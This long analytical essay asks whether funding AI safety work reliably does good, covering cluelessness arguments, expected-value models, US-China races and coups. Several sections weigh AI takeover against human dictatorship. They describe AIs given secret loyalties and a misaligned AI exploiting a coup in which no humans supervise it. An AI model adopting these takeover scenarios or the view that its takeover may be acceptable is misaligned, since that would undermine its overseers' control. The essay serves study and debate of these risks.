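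A commenter objected that this asks too much, because people who work on preventing extinction don't need to estimate every effect until the end of time. They pick a variable, the probability of extinction, and look for ways to lower it, as people do with any practical problem. Whether lowering it would be good is a separate question, which the commenter answered mainly by appealing to the option value of survival.

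Separating the two questions does help. Someone who has already decided that an AI takeover would be terrible can set aside wild animals and aliens for the moment and ask only whether her grant makes a takeover less likely. That question concerns engineers, companies and governments over perhaps the next ten or twenty years.

But the comparison with ordinary practical problems is limited. The commenter called the probability of extinction measurable, but it can't be measured the way malaria deaths can. A charity can count deaths in villages with and without bed nets. There is only one world, it has not yet had an AI takeover, and if it never does, we still won't know how close it came. The donor also can't ignore side effects on the variable she has picked. If safety research speeds up AI and that makes a takeover more likely, the answer to the commenter's narrow question has to include that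 effect.

### Simple arguments and complicated ones

The side effects that worry critics usually involve several steps. Christiano (2013), in *Beware brittle arguments*, thinks objections based on such effects are usually weak, because they need several uncertain claims to be true at once and pick out one drawback while ignoring the many benefits. For example, economic growth usually improves people's lives, but someone can always find a reason to call it bad, such as that it leads people to eat more meat. Good developments also tend to help one another along, so he expects the effect of any one of them to be close to the average.

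The simple argument for AI safety is that people who work on a problem usually make it less serious. A typical counterargument has five steps: the research makes AI more useful, companies earn more from it, investors put in more money, powerful AI arrives sooner, and the lost time matters more than what the research achieved. If each step has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 3%.

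However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If the steps are closely connected, each becomes much more likely once the earlier ones have happened, and there are often other routes to the same outcome. Somebody in 1950 could have made a moon landing look nearly impossible by listing enough things that had to go right. For RLHF, the early steps are no longer purely hypothetical, since even Christiano accepted that ChatGPT may have attracted extra investment.

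There are also simple arguments on the other side. It takes only one step to get from "more talented people are working on AI" to "AI will improve faster". Preferring simple arguments doesn't help a donor choose between two that point in opposite directions.

The growth example has another problem when applied to the far future. Growth has been good for people because better technology improves the lives of those who have it. This is a strong reason to expect growth to help our grandchildren, but a much weaker reason to expect it to lower existential risk, because growth also brings dangerous technologies sooner.

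DiGiovanni's objection to the heuristic is more general. He agrees that an effect becomes less likely as the argument for it gets longer. But this lets us ignore the complicated effects only if their total probability is small or they roughly cancel out, and he sees no good reason to believe either.

An invented example shows when he would be right. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by one unit, for an expected benefit of 0.5 units. It also has a number of indirect effects, each with a 1 in 32 chance of changing the risk by one unit. The donor can't tell how many of these are harmful, but she is confident that between a quarter and three quarters are.

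| Number of indirect effects | Total expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 16 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 32 | Between 0 and 1 |
| 40 | Between −0.125 and 1.125 |

She should go ahead if there are 16 indirect effects, but with 40 she can't tell whether the project does good, even though each indirect effect is sixteen times less likely than the intended one. The dominance argument therefore depends on the number and size of these effects. DiGiovanni gives reasons to think there may be a great many, but he doesn't show that they are large enough in total.

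Another of his examples shows that it can be a mistake to count all catastrophes as one. Imagine that some work moves 10 percentage points of probability from an AI takeover to a future run by benevolent people, but also moves one point from the takeover to a future run by malevolent people. It lowers the overall risk of catastrophe by 10 points. Suppose the benevolent future is worth 0.5, the takeover 0.4 and the malevolent future −1. The change in expected value is then

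0.10 × (0.5 − 0.4) + 0.01 × (−1 − 0.4) = −0.004.

The work does net harm even though it succeeds ten times as often as it backfires. If the takeover were worth 0 instead, the total would be +0.04. So it is too quick to assume, as in premise 3, that side effects on other catastrophes are already covered.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

We can't examine every side effect, but Friederich offers a way to tell which ones matter. He uses a distinction that the philosopher James Woodward developed from David Lewis's work. A causal link is sensitive if quite small changes in the circumstances would break it, and insensitive if it would hold in a wide range of circumstances. For example, flipping a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, and smoking causes lung cancer in people with all sorts of genes and histories. But when helping an old lady cross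 the road leads to the birth of a particular child, the link is sensitive, because it depends on countless other things happening exactly as they did.

Friederich thinks we can ignore sensitive effects like this one. Thousands of other people's actions that day were just as necessary for the child to be born, so it would be arbitrary to hold the helper responsible.

Insensitive effects, by contrast, happen regularly enough for us to foresee them, which can leave a person with real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. But insensitive causes can also be present when cluelessness is simple. In one of Friederich's examples, a traveller reaches a fork in the road with no idea which way leads to her boat. Her choice reliably determines whether she catches it, but her cluelessness is still simple. Friederich claims only that complex cluelessness typically involves insensitive causes.

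This distinction helps the case for bed nets, because researchers can look for any harmful side effects that occur regularly. GiveWell has considered whether the Against Malaria Foundation's nets make mosquitoes more resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, lead to unequal treatment, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich thinks we can also use past experience to answer the older fear that saving lives will lead to ecological collapse, because living standards have greatly improved since people made such predictions.

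Work on existential risk is harder to check. Research on solar geoengineering can limit global warming only if scientists show that it is feasible, politicians then take it seriously, officials plan it, and somebody releases reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Each stage also has other effects. The technology might weaken efforts to cut emissions, and it would change rainfall as well as temperature. These effects would probably occur in many different circumstances, so the donor can't dismiss them as chance. They are also hard to test for, because even a small trial might weaken efforts to cut emissions.

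Friederich thinks this kind of uncertainty is normal for attempts to reduce existential risk. Cutting stockpiles of nuclear weapons might make war more likely, because a country with fewer weapons is less able to retaliate and so a more tempting target. Researchers who make pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics might let one escape. Another of his examples is trying to build advanced AI before careless rivals do. He allows that some "no regrets" actions may reduce existential risk without this uncertainty, but he finds it surprisingly hard to think of good candidates.

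He makes a strong case that these side effects are systematic, so a defender of premise 3 can't assume they cancel. But he doesn't try to estimate their size, and his examples are among the most controversial things anyone does about existential risk. A study of whether an AI lies to its users seems much less likely to have side effects as large as those of starting a new AI company.

Friederich's conclusion is also limited. He counts a situation as problematic even if the agent tentatively expects one act to be better, as long as the reasons are hard to weigh. A donor with a single probability for each outcome could accept everything he says and still follow her tentative expectation. Friederich thinks there may be excellent opportunities to reduce existential risk if it is unusually high now. He objects to people turning to this work specifically to escape complex cluelessness.

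### Asteroids

Searching for asteroids is probably the best candidate for a "no regrets" action. Thorstad thinks long-term benefits outweigh everything else less often than many longtermists suppose, but even he accepts that they might in the case of NASA's Spaceguard Survey.

By 2012 the survey had tracked more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and all of those at least 10 kilometres across in 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of the larger asteroids would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that a warning would let people reduce this chance by a twentieth, either by deflecting the asteroid or by preparing bunkers and food stores. On these assumptions, the survey cut the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 it cost, or about 3.6 in ten billion for the whole $71 million.

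Searching for asteroids leads to a benefit in a few steps, and observing an asteroid doesn't change its course. Astronomers find an asteroid, calculate its orbit and warn governments if it is going to hit us.

Deflecting one does, and a technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. To see how serious this is, let I be the chance of a natural impact and m the chance that somebody uses the technology to cause one. If both kinds of impact are equally likely to cause extinction, the benefit and the harm are

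I × 1% × 5% and m × 1%,

so they cancel when m is a twentieth of I. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the remaining risk of a 10-kilometre impact over the next century is 1 in 150 million. A 1 in 3 billion chance of misuse would therefore be enough to cancel the benefit. Such a plot sounds absurd, since the attacker would probably die too, and moving an object that large is far beyond anyone's present abilities. But nobody can estimate the chance of human malice to within one part in three billion. It isn't clear that having a powerful deflection system ready in advance would make us safer.

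This doubt barely affects the search for asteroids. A catalogue of orbits might help someone choose an asteroid to redirect, but only if they were able to redirect one. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, governments need to pay for deflection only in the very unlikely event that astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. If an impact were certain, *I* would be 1, and the chance of misuse would have to reach 5% before building the system did more harm than good. The doubt doesn't apply to bunkers and stores of food, because they can't be aimed at anyone.

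The search's tiny benefit is still a weakness. If the search also changed the risk of an AI catastrophe by four in ten billion, that side effect would be larger than the effect its supporters care about. Friederich's distinction helps here. An astronomer on the project might later join an AI company and do something important there, but that would happen by chance and could as easily be good as bad. There is no obvious reason why asteroid searches would systematically raise or lower AI risk. This may not satisfy someone who insists on considering every possible systematic effect, however small, but she would then be clueless about practically everything.

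### What makes the direction easier to know

Greaves and MacAskill expect every $100 spent on AI safety to cut existential risk by one in a trillion, which is 2,000 times the reduction from spending the same amount on the Spaceguard Survey. Side effects unrelated to AI therefore matter much less, but side effects on AI itself remain a problem.

| | Searching for asteroids | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
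| Basis for estimating the risk | Astronomical observations | Mostly expert judgment |
| Response to the work | Asteroids don't react | Developers may go faster or take more risks |
| When mistakes show up | The next time someone observes the asteroid | Possibly only when an AI could seize power |
| Whether the work can add to the danger | Hardly, without a way to move asteroids | Yes, if it makes AI more useful or creates false confidence |

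People, unlike asteroids, can adjust to a safety measure in ways that undo it, and this is probably the most important consideration. It also makes pandemic preparation and nuclear disarmament harder to judge than they look, since both involve people who may respond.

AI safety projects differ a lot in these respects. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a bit like searching for asteroids, because it finds a danger without creating one. The comparison is imperfect because a test can miss an ability the model has, and a company may release a model sooner if the test finds nothing. Developing a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably is closer to building a deflection system. It may be very valuable, but it can also help people with bad aims, and it gives companies a better product. By choosing the right project, a donor can know better whether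 her grant will do more good than harm, though the projects where this is clearest may not be the ones that would reduce the risk most.

### The premise that carries the argument

Premise 1 can't show whether the work does good, because high stakes magnify harms as much as benefits. Premise 3 is reasonable for side effects that arise by chance, but the systematic side effects mostly also change the risk of catastrophe. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on a stronger version of premise 2, in which the work's expected reductions in that risk are larger than its expected increases.

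Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 75%, as in Gan's baseline, and $1 billion of safety work prevents 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate. The work then lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's model, losing a month from the final stretch of AI development raises the risk by about two points, so the work would lose its whole benefit if it also shortened that stretch by roughly 11 days.

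That break-even point is uncomfortably close to Christiano's guesses about his own work and ChatGPT, which ranged from a few days to four weeks. But those guesses concern a much earlier period, when a lost day mattered less, and most safety research has far less commercial importance than ChatGPT. If $1 billion prevented 10% of catastrophes instead of 1%, the break-even point would be nearly four months, and it would be much easier to believe that the work helps.

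The intuition that trying usually helps doesn't settle this. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* points out that evolution never rewarded our ancestors for good judgment about the far future. This is a reasonable worry about whether we can tell which futures are good. It has less force against premise 2, which is mainly about what developers and governments will do in the next few years. People have some experience predicting that, but mostly from problems where they could see the results and try again.

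Better evidence is possible, and Greaves and MacAskill call for more research on the numbers. AI companies could record their release plans before they see the results of safety research, so that others could check whether good results led them to release sooner. Funders could predict how much each project would improve safety and how much it would improve capabilities, then publish how accurate their predictions were. Researchers could test whether new safety methods reduce serious failures in real use once companies give the safer models more freedom.

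This evidence wouldn't directly measure the risk of a takeover, but it could confirm or rule out some of the more pessimistic accounts of how safety work might backfire. A donor with definite probabilities might need only a little of it to decide, but one with a set of probability functions needs enough to rule out every function on which the harm outweighs the benefit. For most kinds of AI safety work, nobody has collected that much evidence yet.

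## Whether it matters in a knowable way who controls advanced AI

Much of the work people do on AI safety also changes who has power. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably gives power to whoever issues the instructions. Export controls on chips favour one country over another, and an engineer who takes a job at a careful lab makes that lab stronger. Sometimes the shift in power is the whole point, and sometimes nobody has thought about it. Either way, a donor who wants to know whether her grant does good has to ask three things:

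1. Does the work shift power in the direction she intends?
2. Do the winner's values last?
3. Are they better in the long run than the values that would otherwise have won?

If the work moves a probability of Δp from actor B to actor A, and their futures are worth v_A and v_B, it gains

Δp × (v_A − v_B).

Having A rather than B control advanced AI makes almost no difference if A's values soon drift to where B's would have gone, but if A's values last, the difference could be enormous, for better or worse.

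### Dividing up the future

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the Forethought paper that separates the chance of survival from the quality of the future, MacAskill argues for trying to influence who gets power. He thinks different groups may divide up space roughly in proportion to the power they hold when settlement begins. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first borders could last indefinitely. A slightly larger share of space for a group with better values would then make the future slightly better, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

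To put invented numbers on this, suppose one group would create 10 units of value per star and everyone else would create 1. If the group's share rises from 5% to 6%, the average value per star rises from 1.45 to 1.54, which is about 6% and as good as raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 85%.

The argument shows that who holds power can matter as much as whether humanity survives. But a donor has to pick the right group to support, because supporting the wrong one would make the future worse by the same reasoning.

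### Whether everyone's values would converge

It wouldn't matter who controlled advanced AI if everyone's values eventually converged. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the view that, with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time, perhaps even a dictator would work out what is good and want to bring it about. They write that a surprising number of people who read their drafts held this view.

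Most of what people agree on today is the value of things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Once everyone has enough of these, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, and there they differ. Reflection could drive them further apart, just as two people who start from the same spot may end up far apart if they walk far enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that wealth will make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away about $50 billion.

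If there are objective moral truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to find them strange, and a ruler could choose advisers who already agree with him. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people would end up with exactly the same values. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best.

These are good reasons to think it matters who wins, but they don't show who should win. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that modern Western values shaped the people who now judge them to be an improvement. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might feel the same way about much more authoritarian values. So if values converge, a donor has little reason to care who wins, and if they don't, she has a strong reason to care but no neutral way to choose.

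She could say that she only wants the future to go well by her own standards. Then she just needs to know who is most likely to share them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* says that, on this view, someone who is almost certain that values won't converge on the right ones should try to make her own views decide the future, while someone less sure should try to get future people to reflect more. An obvious drawback of the first policy is that everyone else can adopt it too.

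### Supporting a careful lab

A donor might want the most safety-minded company to build the most powerful AI. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that a great deal could depend on who makes the key decisions during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. He wants those people to be cooperative, humble and emotionally stable, and not to seek power for themselves.

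His reason is that good leaders would help with many problems at once. He suggests treating the value of the future as the product of how well people handle several independent challenges. Suppose there are five, and ordinary leaders would achieve 70% of what is possible on each, while better leaders would achieve 80%. The future would then reach 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of its possible value under ordinary leaders and 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, nearly twice as much, under the better ones.

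Engineers and investors can fairly easily make a particular lab stronger by working for it or funding it. It is less clear whether this helps, because an extra competitor can make the race more dangerous, and the lab may not keep the power it gains. A commenter on Forethought's post about human and AI takeover describes a company that is too worried about safety to use its best model for AI research but doesn't protect the model from theft. The model would then end up with people who are able and willing to break into a major company or government.

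A lab's values may not last either, as the split between OpenAI and Anthropic's founders suggests. Leaders get replaced, investors want returns, and a government might take over a company whose technology became important enough. MacAskill thinks whoever controls superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government, with the project's board having the final say. If so, a donor should care more about who can overrule a chief executive than about how sincere the executive seems.

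The case for backing a careful lab is therefore reasonable but fragile. It is strongest when the support draws talent or customers away from a careless rival without speeding up the field, and when outsiders can check that the lab stays careful once caution puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Slowing a rival country

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei has argued that such controls are essential for slowing China down and ensuring the US wins the AI race. But in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China if it paid a 25% fee (Babic and Wong 2026). A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* found such loosening strange, since chips seem to be the main thing holding China back. The commenter also thought most of the strategic gains from AI might come from automating industry, where China has a better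 chance.

To have a lasting effect, controls only have to work until the period when a lead matters most. But a government can drop them just before then, or use the lead to go faster.

One argument for an American lead, which has little to do with values, is Forethought's point that a country far ahead of its rivals can slow down at the most dangerous moment. A three-month pause is much easier with a one-year lead than with a one-month lead. The US is already ahead, so if China overtook it, the gap would probably be small, and both countries would have to race.

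*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* considers whether American or Chinese Communist Party (CCP) values would be better in the long run. It reaches the familiar conclusion that an American lead is preferable, but gives less weight than usual to present-day repression, because a government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech. Its author acknowledges that secure authoritarian regimes have rarely become less repressive, but tentatively expects people in a CCP-led future to have fairly good lives.

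On this view, such a future would lack moral progress. The best possible society is probably very different from any that exists, and people are more likely to discover it where they can argue for unpopular ideas. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's culture but is far more liberal, which suggests that the problem is the system of government rather than the culture.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the worldview of China's leaders has changed radically several times in the last century, so it makes little sense to assume today's version would last forever. Another leaned slightly towards a CCP-led future, noting that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West and doubting that Western government would survive the arrival of AGI anyway. A third had helped run a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries, in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents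 consistently supported making some people suffer unbearable pain forever, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Online surveys on such odd questions are unreliable, but both figures are alarming for anyone who hopes the right country will win.

Liberal societies could also lock in serious mistakes. They ended some of their worst injustices because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Farmed animals can't do this, and digital minds might not be able to either. MacAskill expects AI companies to train digital minds not to ask for rights, because the companies will want to keep owning them. If an American-led future contained trillions of such minds, free speech among humans might do little for them.

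Still, a society that tolerates critics has some chance of noticing its mistakes, which is a modest reason to prefer a liberal winner, as long as it stays liberal. MacAskill warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need human workers or soldiers.

### How much extra risk a better winner is worth

Helping one side usually means helping it go faster, so a donor has to weigh the benefit of a better winner against a higher risk that AI takes over and nobody wins. Suppose a policy moves 10 percentage points of the probability of winning from a rival to an actor whose future would be worth 10% more than the rival's. The gain is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, in units of the value of the rival's future. If an AI takeover would lose everything, one extra percentage point of takeover risk loses 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which cancels the gain.

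More generally, if the favoured future is worth a fraction g more than the rival's, and a takeover is worth a fraction a of the rival's future, the policy breaks even when the added risk is

Δp × g / (1 − a),

assuming that the extra takeovers replace futures the rival would have run. For a shift of 10 points, this gives:

| How much better the favoured future is | Extra risk allowed if a takeover loses everything | Extra risk allowed if it loses half |
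|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 100% | 10 points | 20 points |

Someone should accept hardly any extra risk to choose between the two futures if they think both would be fairly similar, but a lot if they think only their own side's values would produce much of worth. The second case makes this reasoning dangerous when both sides use it.

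In a simple example, two countries each value their own future at 2, the other's at 1 and a takeover at 0. They start with equal chances. A country that speeds up gains 10 percentage points of probability from its rival and turns another 5 of the rival's points into takeover risk. The table shows the result from one country's point of view.

| Who speeds up | We win | They win | AI takeover | Value to us |
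|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Only us | 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.55 |
| Only them | 35% | 60% | 5% | 1.30 |
| Both | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.35 |

Each country does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, but if both speed up, both are worse off by their own standards than if neither had. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the same point with the space race, in which the US and the Soviet Union kept trying to outdo each other. Trying to make your own values dominate can look like a good bet until you consider how other countries will react. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin similarly criticizes American policy, questioning the assumption that the only rational plan is to accelerate and to deny China technology as much as possible.

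MacAskill is somewhat more hopeful, because the two countries would face this choice repeatedly and each could probably see whether the other was speeding up. They would also have so much to share that a guaranteed 80% of it would be much better for a country than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

People often object to safety rules out of the same worry about losing the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers that the rules' effect on the race is too small to matter, and so small that it's unclear whether they would help or hurt. If that is right, a donor can mostly ignore the effect on the race when she supports modest safety rules, but not when she funds a policy meant to change who wins.

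### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

Safety work could also help a small group of people seize control, since obedient AI could replace the soldiers, officials and police that a would-be dictator needs. Preventing an AI takeover is therefore less valuable if it sometimes leads to a human takeover instead.

Tom Davidson compares the two in the Forethought post that defends the character of present-day AIs, and his comparison suggests that this is a serious drawback. People who would seize power are probably worse than average, as are AIs that would. Davidson expects these people to be self-obsessed and more likely than others to have the narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness that psychologists call the "dark triad". People vary enormously in kindness, so those who seize power could be far less kind than average. A human ruler might also mishandle threats or dangerous technologies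 that a very capable AI would manage well, unless the ruler took the AI's advice.

On the other side, bad people often hurt others to get ahead, and a ruler with absolute power and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from it. Davidson still tentatively leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

The discussion under the Forethought post was mostly about how hard alignment is. If developers can easily give AIs decent values, an AI that took over might still have most of them. But if alignment is very hard, the AI's goals could be almost random, and we can infer little about what it would do from the good behaviour of current chatbots.

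Another objection was that hardly any humans want everyone else dead. Most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. As long as some humans survive, their descendants might also recover from a terrible regime. One reply was that a dictator could come to prefer AI companions, who might be funnier and more attractive than humans, and then have no use for other humans. Past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a dictator who didn't need it would act.

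One commenter thought dictators care mainly about what is near them, so a ruler's own surroundings might be horrible while distant galaxies, which he would never see, turned out fine. Others disagreed because many people have strong and sometimes ugly opinions about how strangers should live, and a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might claim every star as fuel. This is probably the most important disagreement in the thread for the long-run future, and no evidence could settle it because nobody has ever ruled more than part of one planet.

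We can still work out how often this side effect would have to occur for the work to do more harm than good. Suppose an ordinary future under divided human control is worth 1, an AI takeover is worth 0.3 and a human dictatorship 0.1. Preventing an AI takeover gains 0.7 if power stays divided and loses 0.2 if a dictator gets it, so the work does good unless more than 78% of the prevented takeovers turn into dictatorships. If the dictatorship would be so cruel that it is worth −1, the limit falls to 35%. A donor who takes the risk of sadistic rulers seriously therefore has reason to pair alignment research with work to prevent the misuse of obedient AI.

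### Preventing coups

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied how AI could help a small group seize power. Forethought's summary of their analysis lists three main dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Or a few people could get exclusive access to systems that are extremely good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

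Under the proposed remedies, developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and would limit what even senior executives can do with it. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government would oversee its use. These measures would move power away from whoever is best placed to abuse it, without requiring anyone to decide in advance who that is.

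They also have drawbacks. An AI that refuses orders it thinks are wrong is harder to correct when the AI itself is mistaken, and MacAskill accepts that this may be a major trade-off. A country that limits itself in this way might also fall behind one that doesn't.

Preventing a human coup could in principle make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks the opposite is more likely. People who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could hardly ask other humans to supervise it during the coup, which would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity. If a dictatorship is worth 0.4, an AI takeover 0 and a future with neither 1, preventing coups would still do good unless more than 60% of the prevented coups gave way to AI takeovers. If Davidson is right that AI takeover is the lesser evil, preventing coups would do good even then.

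### Whether divided power is reliably better

Dividing power among more people doesn't automatically raise the expected value of the future. In the earlier example, a group with 5% of the power would create 10 units of value per star and everyone else would create 1. If the groups divide the stars according to their power, the average is 1.45 units per star. If a lottery instead gives one group everything, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of power, the expected value is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1, which is also 1.45. An argument for dividing power therefore has to rest on some factor that this comparison leaves out.

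One such thing is selection, since real struggles for power probably favour ruthless people. If the better group had only a 1% chance of winning everything, the expected value would fall to 1.09. Another is the chance to trade. Forethought gives the example of a majority who want a pleasant, ordinary utopia in the Milky Way and a minority who want as much happiness as possible and would gladly take the other galaxies. Both could get nearly everything they want, but only if the minority has something to bargain with. If such trade let the better group use half the stars in our example, the average would rise to 5.5. Finally, critics in a divided world can point out mistakes that a dictator might never hear about.

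A donor doesn't have to know whether American or Chinese values are better, or which lab's leaders are the most trustworthy, to judge that preventing an extreme concentration of power would do good. She can therefore be more confident in that work than in helping a particular actor win. She does have to believe that people who seize absolute power tend to be worse than average, which history makes fairly easy to believe.

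In a divided future, a cruel group that could never conquer the world might still keep a small part of it, with nobody able to interfere. One reader of the post about China feared this, with Western subcultures breaking away to form AI-powered colonies under their own rules. A divided world may also be worse at controlling weapons that could kill everyone. If a divided world that survives is worth 1, a dictatorship that is worth 0.4 and would remove all risk of extinction is better only when the divided world has more than a 60% chance of destroying itself. For a milder regime worth 0.9, the threshold is 10%. A donor can therefore be fairly confident about stopping a tyrant, but much less confident about opposing a democratic alliance that wants a monopoly on the most dangerous AI.

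## The argument that unforeseen considerations leave the sign undetermined

Besides the known reasons to doubt AI safety work, such as complacent companies or alien civilizations, there may be others that nobody has thought of yet. Some could be important enough to reverse the verdict on whether the work does more good than harm. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might have wanted to speed up AI so that it could help prevent other disasters.

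In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that gaps like this leave a donor unable to say whether work on AI safety does more good than harm overall. By unawareness he means that we haven't conceived of some possible outcomes at all, and have conceived of others only coarsely. His argument builds on Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), which starts from the maximality rule. This rule permits an option unless some alternative is better on every probability function in the set that represents a person's beliefs. Mogensen argues that if we accept the rule, and indirect effects are as important and as hard to judge as they seem, many of effective altruists' priorities are in doubt.

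### Three premises

In June 2026, DiGiovanni restated his argument in three premises:

1. The normative premise: to prefer one action to another because of its consequences for everyone, you need to expect, in some sense, that an idealized version of yourself would give it the higher expected value. This idealized self can add up all the possible consequences of both actions.
2. The conceptual premise: if your picture of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting your idealized self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equally. The two actions are then incomparable.
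3. The empirical premise: our picture of any two actions' consequences is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these impartial grounds. This conclusion applies to bed nets and doing nothing as well as AI safety. When a reader asked whether he meant every pair of actions, he said he probably did for now, but much better evidence and theories might one day let us compare some of them.

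The first premise rules out relying on a rule of thumb, such as "prevent disasters", unless we have reason to think that following it leads to better consequences overall. The second rules out precise expected values and the idea that we must always settle on a best guess. Someone could reject the sweeping conclusion but still accept the third premise for AI safety in particular, which would be enough to defeat the escape argument.

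### Coarse outcomes and missing ones

The outcome "a misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge range of futures. In one, the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips. In another, it leaves humans 1% of the universe. DiGiovanni gives each future a value and then considers every reasonable way of weighting them. Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 0.01, on a scale where human control of everything is worth 1. A probability function that gives them weights of 80% and 20% makes a takeover worth 0.002, while one that reverses the weights makes it worth 0.008. Adding futures full of happy or miserable AIs would widen the range much further.

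Even if the outcomes were divided more finely, each category would still contain scenarios that nobody had imagined, and someone would have to estimate the balance of good and bad in it. The number of categories would also grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 and twenty produce more than a million.

DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. It could prevent atrocities against AIs and encourage AIs and humans to cooperate. It could also help a misaligned AI take over, because people who sympathise with AIs may be less willing to restrain them. Suppose we knew that it is hard to tell which AIs are conscious, and that misaligned AIs cooperate more with people who treat them well. We still couldn't say whether the campaign is a good idea without knowing how much more they cooperate.

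We might try to estimate the effect of outcomes nobody has conceived of by extrapolating from the considerations we know about, but those may be a biased sample. People who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, and cautious people more reasons against. The considerations we notice also depend on what we happen to read, whom we talk to, and what the founders of a field found interesting.

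A bias in which considerations people notice can change whether a project looks good or bad overall. Suppose a donor has found twelve considerations in favour of a project and eight against, all equally weighty. If people are twice as likely to notice favourable considerations, only 43% of all the considerations, including those the donor missed, are favourable. If they are twice as likely to notice unfavourable ones, 75% are. DiGiovanni thinks we can't tell whether our biases make projects look better or worse than they are, or by how much.

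### A model of one intervention

DiGiovanni illustrates this with a model of one kind of technical AI safety work. He assumes that the future will soon settle into one of four long-lasting trajectories and that the work changes only their probabilities.

| Trajectory | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans lock in their values | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
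| Relatively benevolent humans lock in theirs | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans lock in theirs | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

"Everything else" includes a war that prevents space settlement, after which aliens might settle the stars instead, as well as all the outcomes nobody has thought of. The value of the work is the sum, over the four trajectories, of the change in probability times the value:

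change in expected value = Σ Δp(i) × v(i).

In his first case, the work lowers the chance of an AI future by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 point goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans and 0.9 to everything else. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, in the order of the table, the total is

(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

Now change only the value of the benevolent human future, from 2.0 to 0.2:

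(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 0.2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = −0.0122.

The same work, with the same effects on every probability, goes from doing good to doing about twice as much harm.

DiGiovanni presents this as a failure of outcome robustness, since the AI future is better than the human one in the second calculation. But the work can do harm in that calculation even if the human future is better. If a benevolent human future is worth 1.0, the total is −0.0042, because only half of the probability taken from the AI future goes to benevolent humans and nearly all the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing. The work breaks even only if the benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the AI one.

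His other two cases concern implementation robustness. In one, an AI future is worth 0 and the catch-all category 0.5. The work's total effect is +0.0005 if it lowers the chance of an AI future by half a percentage point and −0.0045 if it raises that chance by the same amount, with the catch-all's probability adjusting to offset the change. Even a reduction of 0.3 points would leave a slight loss, because the work also makes a malevolent human future more likely and the catch-all less likely.

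In the last case, the work lowers the chance of an AI future by 0.2 percentage points. If all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, the total is +0.0010. If four fifths of it goes to "everything else", which is now worth −0.2 and so worse than the AI future, the total is −0.0003. The work does good only if more than three eighths of the probability goes to benevolent humans.

### If the ranges were narrower

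DiGiovanni calls these figures "wild guesses", but the model can't show that narrower ranges would be unjustified. If the ranges are wide enough, a sum like this can come out positive or negative for almost any project.

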